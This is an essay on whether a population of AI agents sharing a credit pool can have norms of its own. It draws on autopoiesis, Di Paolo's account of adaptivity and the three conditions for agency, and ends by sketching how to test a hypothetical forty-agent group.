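# Testing whether a collective of AI agents has norms of its own: adaptivity and the regulation of viability limits

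## Background: self-maintenance, viability and norms

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that repeatedly observes, decides and acts towards some objective. Suppose two hundred agents share a pool of computing credit, and it runs low. Over the next day they make fewer calls to the model, drop their side projects and stop launching copies of themselves. Spending falls below income and the pool recovers. The spending curve could look the same whether the population detected its own decline and corrected it, or the agents were following an instruction somebody had given each of them to "economise when the balance is under $500".

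Whether a group of agents can have norms of its own depends partly on which description is right. A norm here is a standard by which a system can do well or badly. It need not be moral, and nobody need have stated it. Philosophers and theoretical biologists have long argued about what gives even a bacterium such a standard, and their work supplies most of the concepts needed to ask the same question about a population of programs.

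### Intrinsic and derived norms

A bacterium can fail to swim up a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) use this contrast in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* to show where norms begin to apply. They then consider artefacts, which are harder to classify. A coffee machine can be broken, but what counts as broken depends on the designer's specifications, the setting and what the user wants from it. A machine that no longer heats is useless for making coffee but still works for dispensing cold water.

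The coffee machine's norms are derived, meaning that they belong to a designer, operator or user who applies them to the machine. An intrinsic norm is a standard of better and worse that the system's own organisation sets. The standard example is a bacterium's need for food. Without food, the processes that make it a bacterium stop, regardless of what any observer wants from it.

David Hume held that no number of statements about how a thing is will yield a statement about how it ought to be, which is an objection to deriving norms from facts like these. Barandiaran and Egbert answer with an approach they take from Kant, which is to look for the norm in the conditions that make the thing possible at all. In their example, linguistic communication could not exist if everybody lied all the time, so truthfulness is a norm of communication. The resulting "ought" is modest. It means that the system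 must do something or cease to exist, and it does not make the system's survival good for anybody else. A population of agents could therefore have an intrinsic norm even if its operators had every reason to shut it down.

The view that norms come from a system's present organisation, which Barandiaran and Egbert call the organisational account, has a well-established rival in the evolutionary account. Ruth Millikan, the philosopher most associated with the evolutionary account, locates norms in history. On her view, a mechanism works properly when it does what natural selection favoured it for doing. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse the order, arguing that selection favoured the trait because it already did something for the organism. The dispute matters for AI agents because training is a selection process of a kind, and so is the repeated removal of agents that lose money. On Millikan's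 view, a population with such a history might have norms without any present ability to keep itself going. A test that examines only what the collective needs and does now therefore relies on the organisational account, and an evolutionary theorist could accept all its results and still think the testers should have examined the collective's history.

### Self-production, metabolism and essential variables

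If present organisation sets the norm, we need to know what kind of organisation could do so. The best-known candidate is autopoiesis, or self-production, proposed by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Their *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components, which in turn regenerate the network and mark it off as a unit. A cell is autopoietic because its reactions make the membrane that holds them together, whereas factories make a car's parts. Maturana and Varela also say that a cell draws its own boundary by operating, while an observer decides where a machine like a car begins and ends. They did not think this gave the cell a purpose, because they held that purpose and function belong to the observer's description. Autopoiesis therefore gives a system an identity of its own, but later writers had to add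 the norms.

In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas describes a living thing as an organising form that has itself as its goal and keeps its independence by constantly changing its matter. Unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything, an organism exists only as long as it keeps metabolising. Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, takes up Jonas's phrase "needful freedom" for this condition, in which the organism is free to change its matter but also has to. On Thompson's reading, this self-renewal is normative because it divides events into those that favour the organism's continuation and those that do not.

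Software fits this picture badly in one respect, because a stopped program stays unchanged on a disk, like the stone, and can run again next month. If a population of agents must continually maintain its own existence, that existence has to consist in something other than the stored files, such as a working division of labour that decays without upkeep.

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby made the idea measurable. His essential variables are the quantities that must stay within limits for a system to continue. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one does not affect his survival, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. Ashby thought that an experimenter could find such variables without any prior theory of the organism, by starting it from many different states and seeing which deviations fade and which grow until it has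 turned into something else. On this approach, behaviour is adaptive when it keeps the essential variables within their limits. In lecture slides on Ashby's framework, Di Paolo (2006) calls the alternative dissolution, meaning disintegration or loss of identity.

In the opening case, the population's credit balance is the obvious candidate for an essential variable. But a system can keep a variable within limits that someone else chose, as a thermostat does. Finding that a collective keeps its balance above zero is therefore evidence of an intrinsic norm only if the collective's own organisation makes reaching zero matter.

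Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, argue that Ashby's framework and autopoiesis are fundamentally incompatible, because Ashby describes changes of state in a fixed set of parts, while autopoiesis concerns parts that the system itself makes, transforms and loses. They add that autopoiesis can exist only in domains with the transformative properties of the molecular domain. If they are right, a population of AI agents is probably not autopoietic, since it does not make its members the way a cell makes its enzymes. Even an agent that launches a copy of itself relies on a model that a company trained outside the population.

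Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, took the other extreme. In his preface to Maturana and Varela's essay, he claimed that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic, and listed firms, hospitals, government departments and whole countries. He admitted that at least one of the two presumably disagreed. Beer's list is hard to accept as it stands because he does not check any institution on it against the criteria for autopoiesis, including the most doubtful one, whether a hospital, for example, produces its own components.

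Testing a collective for norms requires only that it maintain itself, so the test does not depend on which of the competing accounts is right. A system maintains itself when its processes preserve the conditions they depend on. A group of agents could do this without producing its own members, provided that the work of some keeps the others working and vice versa.

### Three conditions for agency

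In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) base their account of what an agent is on a property close to that weaker one. They were dissatisfied with the definitions used in computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, for example, counts as an agent anything that an observer can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat meets this definition, as does every AI agent, and the word "agent" in "AI agent" implies nothing more.

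Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions, which they regard as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency in its minimal form.

The first is individuality. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to do it. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds the grouping useful. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a real individual is a network in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The processes need not be chemical. Their examples include social habits, so a collective could also qualify.

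The second condition is interactional asymmetry: the system must be an active source of what passes between it and its environment. This is harder to pin down than it sounds. It cannot mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on modulation, and write it as follows:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

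Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the full set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change the other. The third is asymmetrical because the system changes a few of the conditions, $p$, over some period $T$, and the environment typically does nothing comparable in return. For example, a diver on a cliff edge makes a few muscular movements that change the conditions of the whole interaction, and gravity then pulls the diver down. In a population of AI agents, $p$ might be the rate at which members call the model or the prices they charge one another.

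The third condition, normativity, requires the modulation to follow a norm that the system itself generates. A person with Parkinson's disease is clearly an individual and is the source of their tremors, but the tremors serve no norm of the person's and are not actions. When a mother warms her kitten, the kitten's temperature stays where its body needs it to be, which satisfies a norm of the kitten's, but the mother does the regulating. Similarly, if an operator quietly tops up the credit pool, the operator does the regulating rather than the collective. A bacterium swimming towards food under the control of its own metabolism meets all three conditions.

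The question about the credit pool concerns the third condition. It also depends partly on the first, individuality, because a norm has to belong to something. If there is no fact about what the collective is, there is no fact about what would be good or bad for it. How much individuality is enough is debatable, but the collective must at least be unified enough for its ending to be a different event from the ending of its members. Asymmetry matters later, and only for deciding who made a correction.

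Even if a collective did maintain itself, that would not be enough to show that it has norms of its own. Di Paolo has argued that self-maintenance alone gives a system only the difference between lasting and falling apart. He adds adaptivity, the capacity to distinguish tendencies towards its viability limit from tendencies away from it, and to counter those that lead towards it.

### Agents, collectives and operator rules

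A collective is a population of AI agents considered as one candidate system, apart from its members. It is called a candidate because the population may turn out to be only a number of programs running at once. An operator rule is any instruction, objective, quota or automatic mechanism that the people running the agents have set. This includes a line in a prompt, or a script that throttles an agent that has no information about it. A mechanism can be an operator rule even if it sits inside the system. Barandiaran and colleagues treat a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the system's current state and organisation, as an external constraint, wherever it is located.

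Deployments of roughly this kind exist. On build or die, a commercial platform for AI agents, each agent has its own balance, cryptocurrency wallet and profit and loss, according to the company's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups*. An agent pays for its model calls out of a deposit, can sell services to other agents or to people for very small payments, and "dies" when its working balance crosses zero. The company says that many of its agents earn money, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. The platform's public profile of one agent, *paid-apijj*, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, lists it as "critical" after six cycles of activity, with less than a day of credit left.

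Some of this thrift may come from the platform rather than the agent, although the company's vocabulary encourages reading it as a struggle to survive. According to the same profile, an agent's tier determines which tools it can use and how often it wakes, with longer cycles for the higher tiers. An agent that drops to a lower tier may therefore spend less even if its own decisions have not changed.

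Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes a similar mechanism in Automaton, an open-source agent template from a project named Conway. A recurring check monitors the agent's wallet. The agent economises when the balance runs low, and its loop stops when the balance reaches zero. The developers built this behaviour into the template, so an Automaton that economises has so far shown only that the template works.

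Neither example is yet a case of a collective correcting itself. On build or die, each agent has its own balance, and the population can continue after one agent reaches zero and stops. But the agents trade, and if enough of them came to depend on one another's services, they might form an organisation that could fail as a whole while some of its members still had money. Whether such an organisation exists would have to be investigated, both here and in a group of agents with a shared pool.

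That investigation has to follow a particular order. Before measuring anything, the experimenter has to define the collective and what would count as its dissolution, since otherwise any outcome can be redescribed afterwards as survival. The next step is to map the collective's limits by identifying which variables are essential and from which states it can no longer recover by its own activity. The experimenter needs this map to learn anything from disturbing the collective, by draining credit or removing members, and watching whether it responds to the approach of a limit or merely happens to survive. Any response then has to be traced to its sources, because prompts, quotas and throttles will account for some of it and may account for all. The experimenter can interpret the result only after this step, because its significance for the collective depends on how much of the correction remains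 once the operators' share is subtracted.

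## Di Paolo's argument that self-maintenance is not enough

Weber and Varela (2002) claimed in *Life after Kant* that a system which produces itself has, for that reason alone, a point of view from which things are good or bad for it. Di Paolo (2005) presented his argument as a correction to this bolder claim. He thinks that bacteria do have such a point of view, but not merely because they produce themselves.

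If Weber and Varela are right that evaluation comes with self-production, an experimenter could show that a collective of AI agents has norms of its own just by showing that it produces itself. Di Paolo's argument implies that this would not be enough, because a collective could keep itself going for months without registering whether it was doing well or badly.

### From self-production to value

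Weber and Varela begin with the cell, which has to keep producing itself to exist. They infer that the cell has a basic purpose, to maintain its own identity. In their words, self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". This gives them a norm by which the cell succeeds if it continues to exist and fails if it doesn't.

Weber and Varela then move from this norm to evaluation. They argue that because everything the cell does serves its continuation, an outside stimulus can matter to the cell only through its effect on that continuation. Each encounter therefore has a positive or negative value for the cell, which approaches or escapes accordingly. They conclude that the cell has a perspective, from which its surroundings are a world where every contact has some value, rather than neutral physical matter. In this sense, they call even the simplest organism subjective.

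Their sugar example comes from an essay Varela published in 1991, and he used it again in *Patterns of Life* (1997). A physicist can describe a bacterium in a sucrose gradient by the effect of sucrose on the membrane, the viscosity of the liquid and the beating of the flagella, the filaments that propel the cell. Sucrose is food because the bacterium swims towards it and uses it to go on existing, not because of anything in that description. Without the bacterium as a unit, the same molecules obey the same laws but have no significance for anything.

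Varela also described what triggers the evaluation, which he called "breakdowns" in autopoiesis. A breakdown could be minor, like a change in the concentration of some metabolite, or major, like a tear in the cell's boundary. He held that every breakdown starts some action on what is missing. In 1997 he still insisted that this implied no purpose, but by 2002 he and Weber explicitly called it purpose.

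### Where the inference fails

Di Paolo accepts that self-production gives a system a norm. He rejects the next step as it stands, because a system can be subject to a norm without having any access to how well it is meeting it. *Extended Life* (Di Paolo, 2008) restates this reasoning, which depends on what autopoiesis means in Maturana and Varela's original theory.

In that theory, autopoiesis is all or nothing, so a system either has the self-producing organisation or lacks it. Time matters only through the idea of conservation. As the parts keep changing, either the organisation survives or the system disintegrates. A cell with a week's food and a cell with ten minutes' food are therefore equally autopoietic, and the norm that self-production provides does not rank one above the other.

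Di Paolo illustrates the point with a fall from a cliff. By the standard of conservation, only the crash is bad, because the processes that keep the body alive continue and its organisation stays intact until impact. An onlooker can see that the fall is going badly by comparing the present with the future. For the fall to be bad for the system itself before it lands, the approaching ground has to affect how the system operates during the fall.

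Bacteria climb sugar gradients, but Di Paolo argues that we also cannot deduce this from the fact that they produce themselves. A bacterium with just enough sucrose to keep producing itself already satisfies the definition of autopoiesis, and would satisfy it no better if it moved to a nearby spot with more. The definition gives it no reason to leave a patch that is running out either, because it remains autopoietic until it starves. Di Paolo concludes that some further property must explain the climbing.

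This also rules out breakdowns in Varela's sense. If autopoiesis has no degrees, it cannot break down partially, so any breakdown means the system dies.

Defenders of autopoiesis have often filled the gap by comparing it to homeostasis, the process by which a body holds a variable such as temperature steady, and saying that an autopoietic system regulates its own organisation in the same way. Di Paolo answers that a homeostatic variable can go out of bounds and come back, but a system whose organisation has gone out of bounds is already dead. The definition also includes systems that survive by luck. A system that cannot compensate for any disturbance would still be autopoietic, however briefly, if it happened to sit where nothing disturbed it.

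Di Paolo also rejects the idea that autopoiesis comes in degrees, so that a hungry cell would count as slightly less self-producing than a well-fed one. He thinks this would bring back the habit of recognising life by a checklist (growth, reproduction, responsiveness and so on), which the theory was meant to replace. It would also tie every difference in cognitive ability to a difference in metabolism, when organisms plainly care about things that barely affect their metabolism.

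Thompson, who otherwise reads Jonas much as Weber and Varela do, accepts Di Paolo's correction and extends it. He holds that autopoiesis alone is not enough even for something to be recognisably alive.

Weber and Varela could reply that they were writing about real cells, which regulate themselves, and they do describe organisms as self-regulating in passing. But then their argument depends on regulation, and they have attributed its results to self-production. The mistake is harmless for cells, which always do both, but we cannot assume that a population of programs that produces itself also regulates itself.

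### The definition of adaptivity

Di Paolo lists several requirements for what must be added to self-maintenance. It must come in degrees, respond to situations according to their consequences for the system, and be capable of malfunctioning. It must also let the system act with respect to situations that have not happened, even though only the system's present state and surroundings can cause what it does. A system can meet this last requirement because its present state includes the direction in which it is heading. If it can register that it is falling, for example, it can respond before it crashes.

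Di Paolo calls the missing property adaptivity. He defines it as a system's capacity to regulate its own states and its relation to the environment, so a cell can be adaptive by altering its internal chemistry or by swimming away. Each qualification he adds to this definition affects what would count as evidence.

The capacity need only operate "in some circumstances". A bacterium that avoids starvation but has no defence against a new poison is still adaptive. Di Paolo also allows for systems that handle only a few kinds of disturbance, react only after harm has begun, or succeed only in a rough statistical sense. One failure therefore does not refute the claim that a system is adaptive, but the claim means little until somebody specifies which circumstances it covers.

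To be adaptive, the system must respond when its states are "sufficiently close" to the limits of its viability, but it can drift without responding when it is far from them. An experimenter who takes five per cent from a full credit pool and sees no reaction has therefore learned very little about whether the system is adaptive. Di Paolo gives no figure for "sufficiently". He says that observers have to agree on how to measure distance from the limit and on the grain and timescale of observation, and that their agreement should reflect real danger to the system.

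Near the limits, "tendencies are distinguished and acted upon" according to whether they lead towards the limits or away from them. This clause concerns the direction in which a system is moving as well as its position. Two populations might each have $300 left, one with a falling balance and the other with a rising one. A mechanism that reacts only to the amount treats them alike, so on a strict reading it does not distinguish the tendencies.

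Finally, the system must change the dangerous tendencies into safer ones, or at least move them in that direction. Suppose the limit is zero credit, and a population with $300 earns $10 an hour and spends $40, so it has ten hours left. If the agents cut spending to $20 an hour, they have thirty hours, and the tendency is closer to a safe one but still leads to zero. If they spend $10, the balance holds steady, and if they spend less, it recovers. In the 2005 wording, the new tendency must lead away from the limit. In the restatement in *Extended Life*, it only has to stop approaching the limit, so a steady balance would be enough.

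In symbols (which are not Di Paolo's), let $d$ be the distance from the present state to the nearest limit and $\varepsilon$ the distance that counts as sufficiently close. Let $\dot d_0$ be the rate at which $d$ would change without the regulation, and $\dot d_1$ the rate with it. Then, in the circumstances that the capacity covers,

$$d<\varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \dot d_0<0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \dot d_1>\dot d_0 .$$

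Di Paolo adds that future states must not reach the limit "with an outward velocity", so $\dot d_1$ must rise to zero or above by the time $d$ reaches zero. Slowing a decline is only a partial success, because a system that never does more than that will eventually die.

The formula omits the requirement that the improvement come about "as a consequence" of the system's having distinguished the tendencies. If a customer happens to make a large payment just as the pool is emptying, the inequality holds even though the system has not regulated anything.

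### Monitoring, regulation and degrees

That causal link is why adaptivity takes both monitoring and regulation. A population could track its balance to the cent, forecast the hour at which it would run out, and change nothing. Its monitoring would be perfect and it would go under on schedule. Another population might cut its spending every Friday whatever the balance. The habit could save it in a lean week, but it would cut just as hard in a week when the agents ought to have been spending, because nothing connects the cuts to the danger. (Di Paolo also divides an adaptive act into phases, which bear on how to time an experiment.)

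Di Paolo's definition requires monitoring but doesn't mention a gauge or control centre. In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) go further and argue that an adaptive system needs a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the processes that build and maintain the system. This subsystem can then switch those processes between alternatives. An engine that is running out of fuel burns less because the shortage slows it, whereas a driver who sees the gauge eases off while the engine could still run at full speed. Similarly, a population of AI agents will spend less when calls to the model start to fail for lack of credit, whether or not the population is regulating anything.

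Requiring a subsystem may be too strict, since it could exclude regulation that is spread through a whole network. But it at least gives an experimenter something definite to look for, namely a change in activity that depends on the approaching shortage but is not simply forced by it.

Unlike autopoiesis, adaptivity comes in degrees. One system may respond earlier than another, more reliably, or to more kinds of threat. This lets Di Paolo rescue the notion of a breakdown by redefining it as the severity of a dangerous tendency, measured by how little time it allows and how much of its resources the system must use to counter it. Losing $1 an hour from a pool of $300 is a minor breakdown, because it leaves twelve days to respond. Losing $30 an hour is a serious one, even though the organisation is equally intact in both cases.

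Malfunction also becomes possible. Agents might correctly detect that the collective is running out of money, then try to save some by shutting down the one member whose services bring in the income, which would make the shortage worse.

On Di Paolo's account, adaptivity can also be recursive, meaning that a system can regulate how it regulates itself. Suppose a group of agents always starts economising when its balance falls to $500. During a busy week it finds that this is too late, so it raises the trigger to $800 for busy periods. A group with a fixed trigger might still be adaptive in some circumstances, but it would have fewer ways to cope when those circumstances changed.

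The original norm remains, because the system's self-production still determines what counts as failure. Adaptivity lets the system register how near it is to failure and act on it. Whether self-production and regulation together amount to a norm is a separate question, and some critics disagree with Di Paolo about it.

### Surviving a disturbance and responding to it

Every autopoietic system tolerates some disturbance, or it would not last. Di Paolo calls this tolerance robustness. He treats adaptivity as a special form of it, in which the system monitors disturbances and compensates for where they are leading. A system that is only robust does not register threats. Two models of very simple cells show the difference, although the second is a less clear example.

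Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published the first minimal simulation of autopoiesis in 1974. As Varela describes it, particles of substrate and a few catalysts move at random over a two-dimensional grid. The catalysts turn substrate into monomers, the monomers bond into chains, and the links eventually decay. Sometimes a chain closes into a loop around a catalyst. The loop lets substrate in, holds the catalyst inside and lets very few monomers out. When a link decays, a nearby monomer usually fills the hole.

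Varela saw this repair as the beginning of action on what the system lacks, but Di Paolo counts it as robustness. The rules of the simulation support Di Paolo's reading, because they do not change when the membrane breaks. The catalysts make monomers in the same way whether or not there is a hole, and the monomers drift at random and bond where they can. If links began to decay faster than the supply of monomers could replace them, no process in the simulation would speed up to compensate.

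Di Paolo contrasts the simulated loop with the chemoton, a theoretical minimal cell proposed by Tibor Gánti. The chemoton responds to the pressure that builds up inside it, whereas the loop merely withstands what happens to it. *Two Different Template Replicators Coexisting in the Same Protocell* (Zachar, Fedor and Szathmáry, 2011) explains how the chemoton works. It has three chemical subsystems: a metabolic cycle, a membrane, and a template molecule that copies itself. The metabolic cycle turns food into more of its own ingredients and into raw material for the other two. Copying the template releases a by-product that the membrane needs to grow. The three therefore have to grow roughly in step until the cell divides.

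In many versions of the chemoton model, template copying starts only when the concentration of monomers passes a threshold. Zachar and colleagues left this threshold out of their simulation, and the chemoton still grew and divided regularly. They also started it with quantities far from the usual ones, and each component returned to its typical level. These results are a reason for caution about treating the threshold as a simple sensor that delays growth until the cell's internal state is right for it.

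They call this self-regulation, but in their program the cell divides when its membrane reaches a preset number of molecules, 200 in one series of runs. A switch they wrote then suspends the ordinary reactions until the membrane has halved. Neither the threshold nor internal pressure has anything to do with the regular rhythm. Van Segbroeck and colleagues simulated the chemoton with random fluctuations, kept the threshold, and also found that it settled to a single stable division time. So a steady cycle appears with or without the supposed sensor.

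Di Paolo's contrast still holds, but only for versions of the chemoton in which pressure changes what the cell does. Someone who saw only the regular divisions could not tell which version they were watching.

### Two restrictions on any test

Di Paolo's definition refers to the limits of a system's viability but doesn't say what kind of system can have them. So his first restriction is that a feedback mechanism that isn't part of a self-producing system serves a purpose external to it. A thermostat counters the cooling of a room, but nothing happens to the thermostat if the room drops to 5°C.

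Barandiaran and Moreno make the same point about missiles that correct their course towards a target. They add that a remote-controlled robot may deal cleverly with every obstacle in its path, but the adaptivity belongs to whoever is controlling it.

The restriction applies to much current engineering. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) draws on adaptivity to design AI systems that govern their behaviour by internal variables, much as an animal's behaviour depends on signals from its own body. It treats adaptivity and the continuous generation of the system's own identity as necessary for intentional agency, but possibly not sufficient. A designer who gives a program a variable called "energy" and instructs it to keep that variable high has supplied some regulation, but has not thereby made the program's existence depend on the variable.

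*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) dissents, arguing that Ashby had already dealt with the worry because his essential variables ground adaptivity in the system's own conditions of viability. This answer is fair for an animal's body temperature but poor for a machine whose builder picked both the variable and its permitted range.

Taken literally, the restriction would exclude almost any collective of AI agents, since such a collective is probably not autopoietic. But by 2008 Di Paolo treated autopoiesis as one instance of a more general kind of system, the network of interdependent processes that Barandiaran and colleagues also require of an individual. If a collective is not such a network, evidence that it regulates its credit balance shows only that somebody has built a good regulator.

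Di Paolo's second restriction is that watching a system's responses, "Turing-test style", cannot settle whether it is adaptive. The phrase refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge whether a machine can think from its typed answers alone. The simulated membrane heals and the chemoton divides on time, so both look purposeful from outside, although neither is adaptive. Conversely, an adaptive system may do nothing because the danger is still too remote, or because the experimenter has chosen a threat that its adaptivity does not cover.

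The investigator therefore has to examine how the system is organised by finding the process that detects an approaching limit, tracing how it changes the system's behaviour, and checking whether the process itself depends on the system it protects. A record of successful recoveries is not enough to establish whether the system regulated itself, was merely robust, or had outside help.

There is an extra reason to insist on it with language models, because they have learned from a lot of human writing, much of it by people worried about money. An agent can write its colleagues a moving appeal to save credit before they all die, and this may have no effect on what any of them spends.

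## Deciding what the collective is and what its dissolution would be

When an agent warns its colleagues that "we" are running out of credit, "we" could mean the agents, the work they do together or the company that deployed them. Each of these can end while the others continue. An experimenter who wants to know whether a collective detects its own decline must therefore first specify what would be declining.

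A collective and its members can each outlast the other, so we can't define the collective simply as its agents. A school outlasts all its teachers, and an operator might replace every agent in a group over a few months without interrupting the group's work. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, observe that human societies form institutions that do not depend on the people passing through them, and that these institutions make up for the instability of groups that consist only of people behaving together.

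The members can also outlast the collective. Stapleton and Froese describe a simulation of two robots, each with a single artificial neuron, whose neurons oscillated and even behaved chaotically while the robots interacted. One such neuron cannot do this alone, so the behaviour would end if the robots lost contact, though both would keep running. Similarly, if a software update stopped forty agents from reading one another's messages and files, all forty would still answer prompts and spend credit, but each would be working alone. The collective would be gone, even though a dashboard would show all forty agents as healthy.

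### Whether a collective can be an agent

Much of the relevant argument comes from the enactive approach, a school in cognitive science that includes Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo and explains mind by the self-maintaining activity of living things. Its model case is a single cell, so it is not obvious that the approach can apply to collectives. Stapleton and Froese argue that it can, because the three conditions for agency (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) do not refer to metabolism.

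In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated lifelike flocking with three rules: each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays near the centre. Stapleton and Froese take flocks as their first case. They allow that a flock may be an individual, since it forms itself without an observer's help, and that it mostly moves itself. But they doubt that it has norms, because it exists only while the birds follow the rules. To regulate itself, the flock would have to change those rules, and it would then stop being a flock.

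This argument seems too quick. A flock could keep all three rules but change their strength, for example by bunching more tightly when it was about to scatter. But the argument does show that an experimenter needs to find a feature of the collective that can vary without making it a different collective.

Insect colonies are their most convincing case. The workers are so specialised that they cannot survive alone, and chemical markers determine which insects belong. Individual insects respond to food stores, outside threats and nest temperature, and their responses keep these conditions within the range the colony can tolerate. *'Inter-Identities' in Life, Mind, and Society* (Etxeberria, Ruiz-Mirazo and Damiano, 2021) summarises a study by Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno that also emphasises regulation and describes some colonies, including those of honeybees, as hierarchical networks of control.

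Stapleton and Froese still have a reservation about ant colonies, which hold together through behaviour and have no single body, so each ant has to walk when the colony moves. They conclude that collective agency is coherent but comes in degrees, and that nobody can judge it from a single moment. They are more sceptical that a collective can have a unified point of view, which they think would require physical integration into one living body.

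They were unimpressed by the software of their day because its designers set its boundaries and goals. They reserve the term "collective agency" for agents made of agents, so they would not apply it to a genuine agent made of programs that are not agents themselves. That restriction does not matter for the test, because a collective of programs could have norms that the individual programs lack, just as a cell has norms although its molecules have none.

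Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that a human group can meet the three conditions for agency without being alive, because its members' interactions, many of them linguistic, create and maintain its identity and norms. One of the examples, from the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass, is a queue, which makes people behave in ways that no individual in it could impose. Tomczyk's claim that the queue itself produces this norm is doubtful, because people know how to queue before they arrive. AI agents also bring conventions with them from training, so orderly behaviour in a new group may come entirely from that training.

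The main objection Tomczyk considers, from John Mingers, is that a group does not produce its members, as a self-producing system would have to, and that members can leave when they like and belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid this problem by treating communications as the components of a social system, each giving rise to others. Mingers replies that Luhmann does not explain how communications arise from what individual people do.

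An experimenter can partly supply the missing explanation for AI agents. Logs can record which messages an agent read before it wrote its own, and the experimenter can rerun the agent without one of those messages to see what changes. But Tomczyk's conclusion does not transfer directly to AI agents, since Tomczyk holds that a group meets the conditions of asymmetry and normativity because its members are alive. Tomczyk does not rule out entirely artificial systems, but leaves them for separate treatment.

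### Finding a group's core

Barandiaran, Calleja-López and Cozzo (2020), in *Defining Collective Identities in Technopolitical Interaction Networks*, offer a way to compute a group's boundary. They define a collective identity as a communication network that sustains itself, because repeated and coordinated exchanges hold the network together and the network gives rise to more of them. They take a set of accounts on a social network, draw an arrow wherever one account influences another, and discard the weak arrows. They then divide the accounts into communities that interact more among themselves than with outsiders. Within each community they look for a strongly connected component, a set in which the arrows lead from any member to any other.

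This component is the core. An account that only receives information from the core is part of its audience, and one that only supplies information to it is a source. Membership in the core therefore doesn't depend on loyalty to the group, and even a devoted follower can be outside it.

They applied the method to retweets during the three-week campaign before Spain's general election of April 2019, in a network of 133,734 accounts. The Socialist party, which won, had the largest core, at about 4 per cent of its community. The community around another party, Ciudadanos, was the sixth largest but had no core. Many of its accounts were active, but they didn't influence one another enough to meet the definition.

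Members of the Spanish party Ciudadanos could also meet, phone each other and vote, so evidence from a single channel could not show that the party did not exist. Similarly, an experimenter who reads only the messages between AI agents may miss coordination through shared files.

The method needs two changes before it can identify a collective whose survival is at stake. First, it has to cover longer periods. Barandiaran, Calleja-López and Cozzo studied short ones and say that work on how identities split or become extinct remains to be done. Second, to test for self-maintenance, the arrows have to represent dependence instead of influence, because two people can retweet each other for years without either needing the other in order to continue.

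### Habits and their collective equivalent

The dependence does not have to be metabolic. Di Paolo allows for norms in other self-sustaining patterns, and his main example is habit. Crossing a field by the same route every day wears a path, which makes the route easier to take again. In *Extended Life* he remarks that habits, as self-sustaining structures, are never bad for themselves. Smoking can ruin the smoker's lungs while the habit persists. A collective's norms, if it has any, could likewise be bad for its members or its operators.

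Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applied the three conditions for agency to patterns of this kind in a simulated robot. The robot's sensors and motors are coupled to a medium that changes as the robot behaves. Each time the robot goes through a sequence of sensor readings and motor movements, it becomes more likely to go through a similar one again. Egbert argues that some of the resulting patterns qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. The individual here is the pattern, since the robot would still exist if the pattern disappeared.

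Egbert also compared this adaptation with two ways in which bacteria steer, one where the response to a chemical depends on the cell's metabolism and one where it does not. A similar comparison would be useful for a collective, because its agents might respond to a warning signal whether or not it reflected the state of their organisation.

The simulation supports the claim that a pattern without a metabolism can meet the conditions. It does not show that populations of AI agents contain such patterns, because its designers built in the rule that repetition makes further repetition more likely.

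A collective's equivalent of a habit may be a working arrangement that renews the conditions it needs to continue. For example, agents might record their failed jobs in a shared memory. Later agents read the records and avoid the same mistakes, which makes the memory worth consulting and adding to. If they stopped adding to it, it would go out of date, they would stop consulting it, and the arrangement would be over even though every agent and every file remained. A report that a timer produces each night is different, because it would keep appearing even if no agent read it.

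### A group of forty agents

Suppose a company runs 40 agents that write small programs for paying customers. Ten scouts find jobs and write briefs, eighteen builders write the programs, eight checkers test and deliver them, and four curators maintain a shared memory of prices, known faults and customers' requirements. Customers' payments go into a common pool, which funds every agent's calls to the model.

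The experimenter starts by listing the processes. A process here is an activity, such as checking, and several agents may carry it out. Next comes a drawing of which process depends on which, where an arrow from A to B means that B would run down if A stopped:

$$\text{scouting} \to \text{building} \to \text{checking} \to \text{curating} \to \text{scouting}$$

Builders need briefs, and checkers need programs to test. Curators rely on the checkers' reports of what failed, and scouts rely on the memory to know which jobs the group can do and what to charge.

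The experimenter can infer these arrows from logs, but has to interrupt a process to confirm them. Suppose the experimenter suspends the four curators, and within a week the scouts, relying on outdated records, are taking so many unsuitable jobs that scouting has become useless. The arrow from curating to scouting is then real. Enactive writers call this kind of dependence precariousness. If scouting continues as before because a company script refreshes the memory every night, the loop does not close within the group.

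A closed loop can still need supplies from outside. The group depends on electricity and on a model that somebody else trained, much as a bacterium depends on sugar. The script does one of the jobs that make up the loop, so it is not just an outside supply.

The processes must also be strongly connected, with a path of arrows from every process to every other. It is not enough for each process to support one process and be supported by another. For example, scouting and building might sustain each other, as might checking and curating, with a single arrow from building to checking. Every process would then give and receive support, but the scouts and builders could carry on after the checkers and curators had gone.

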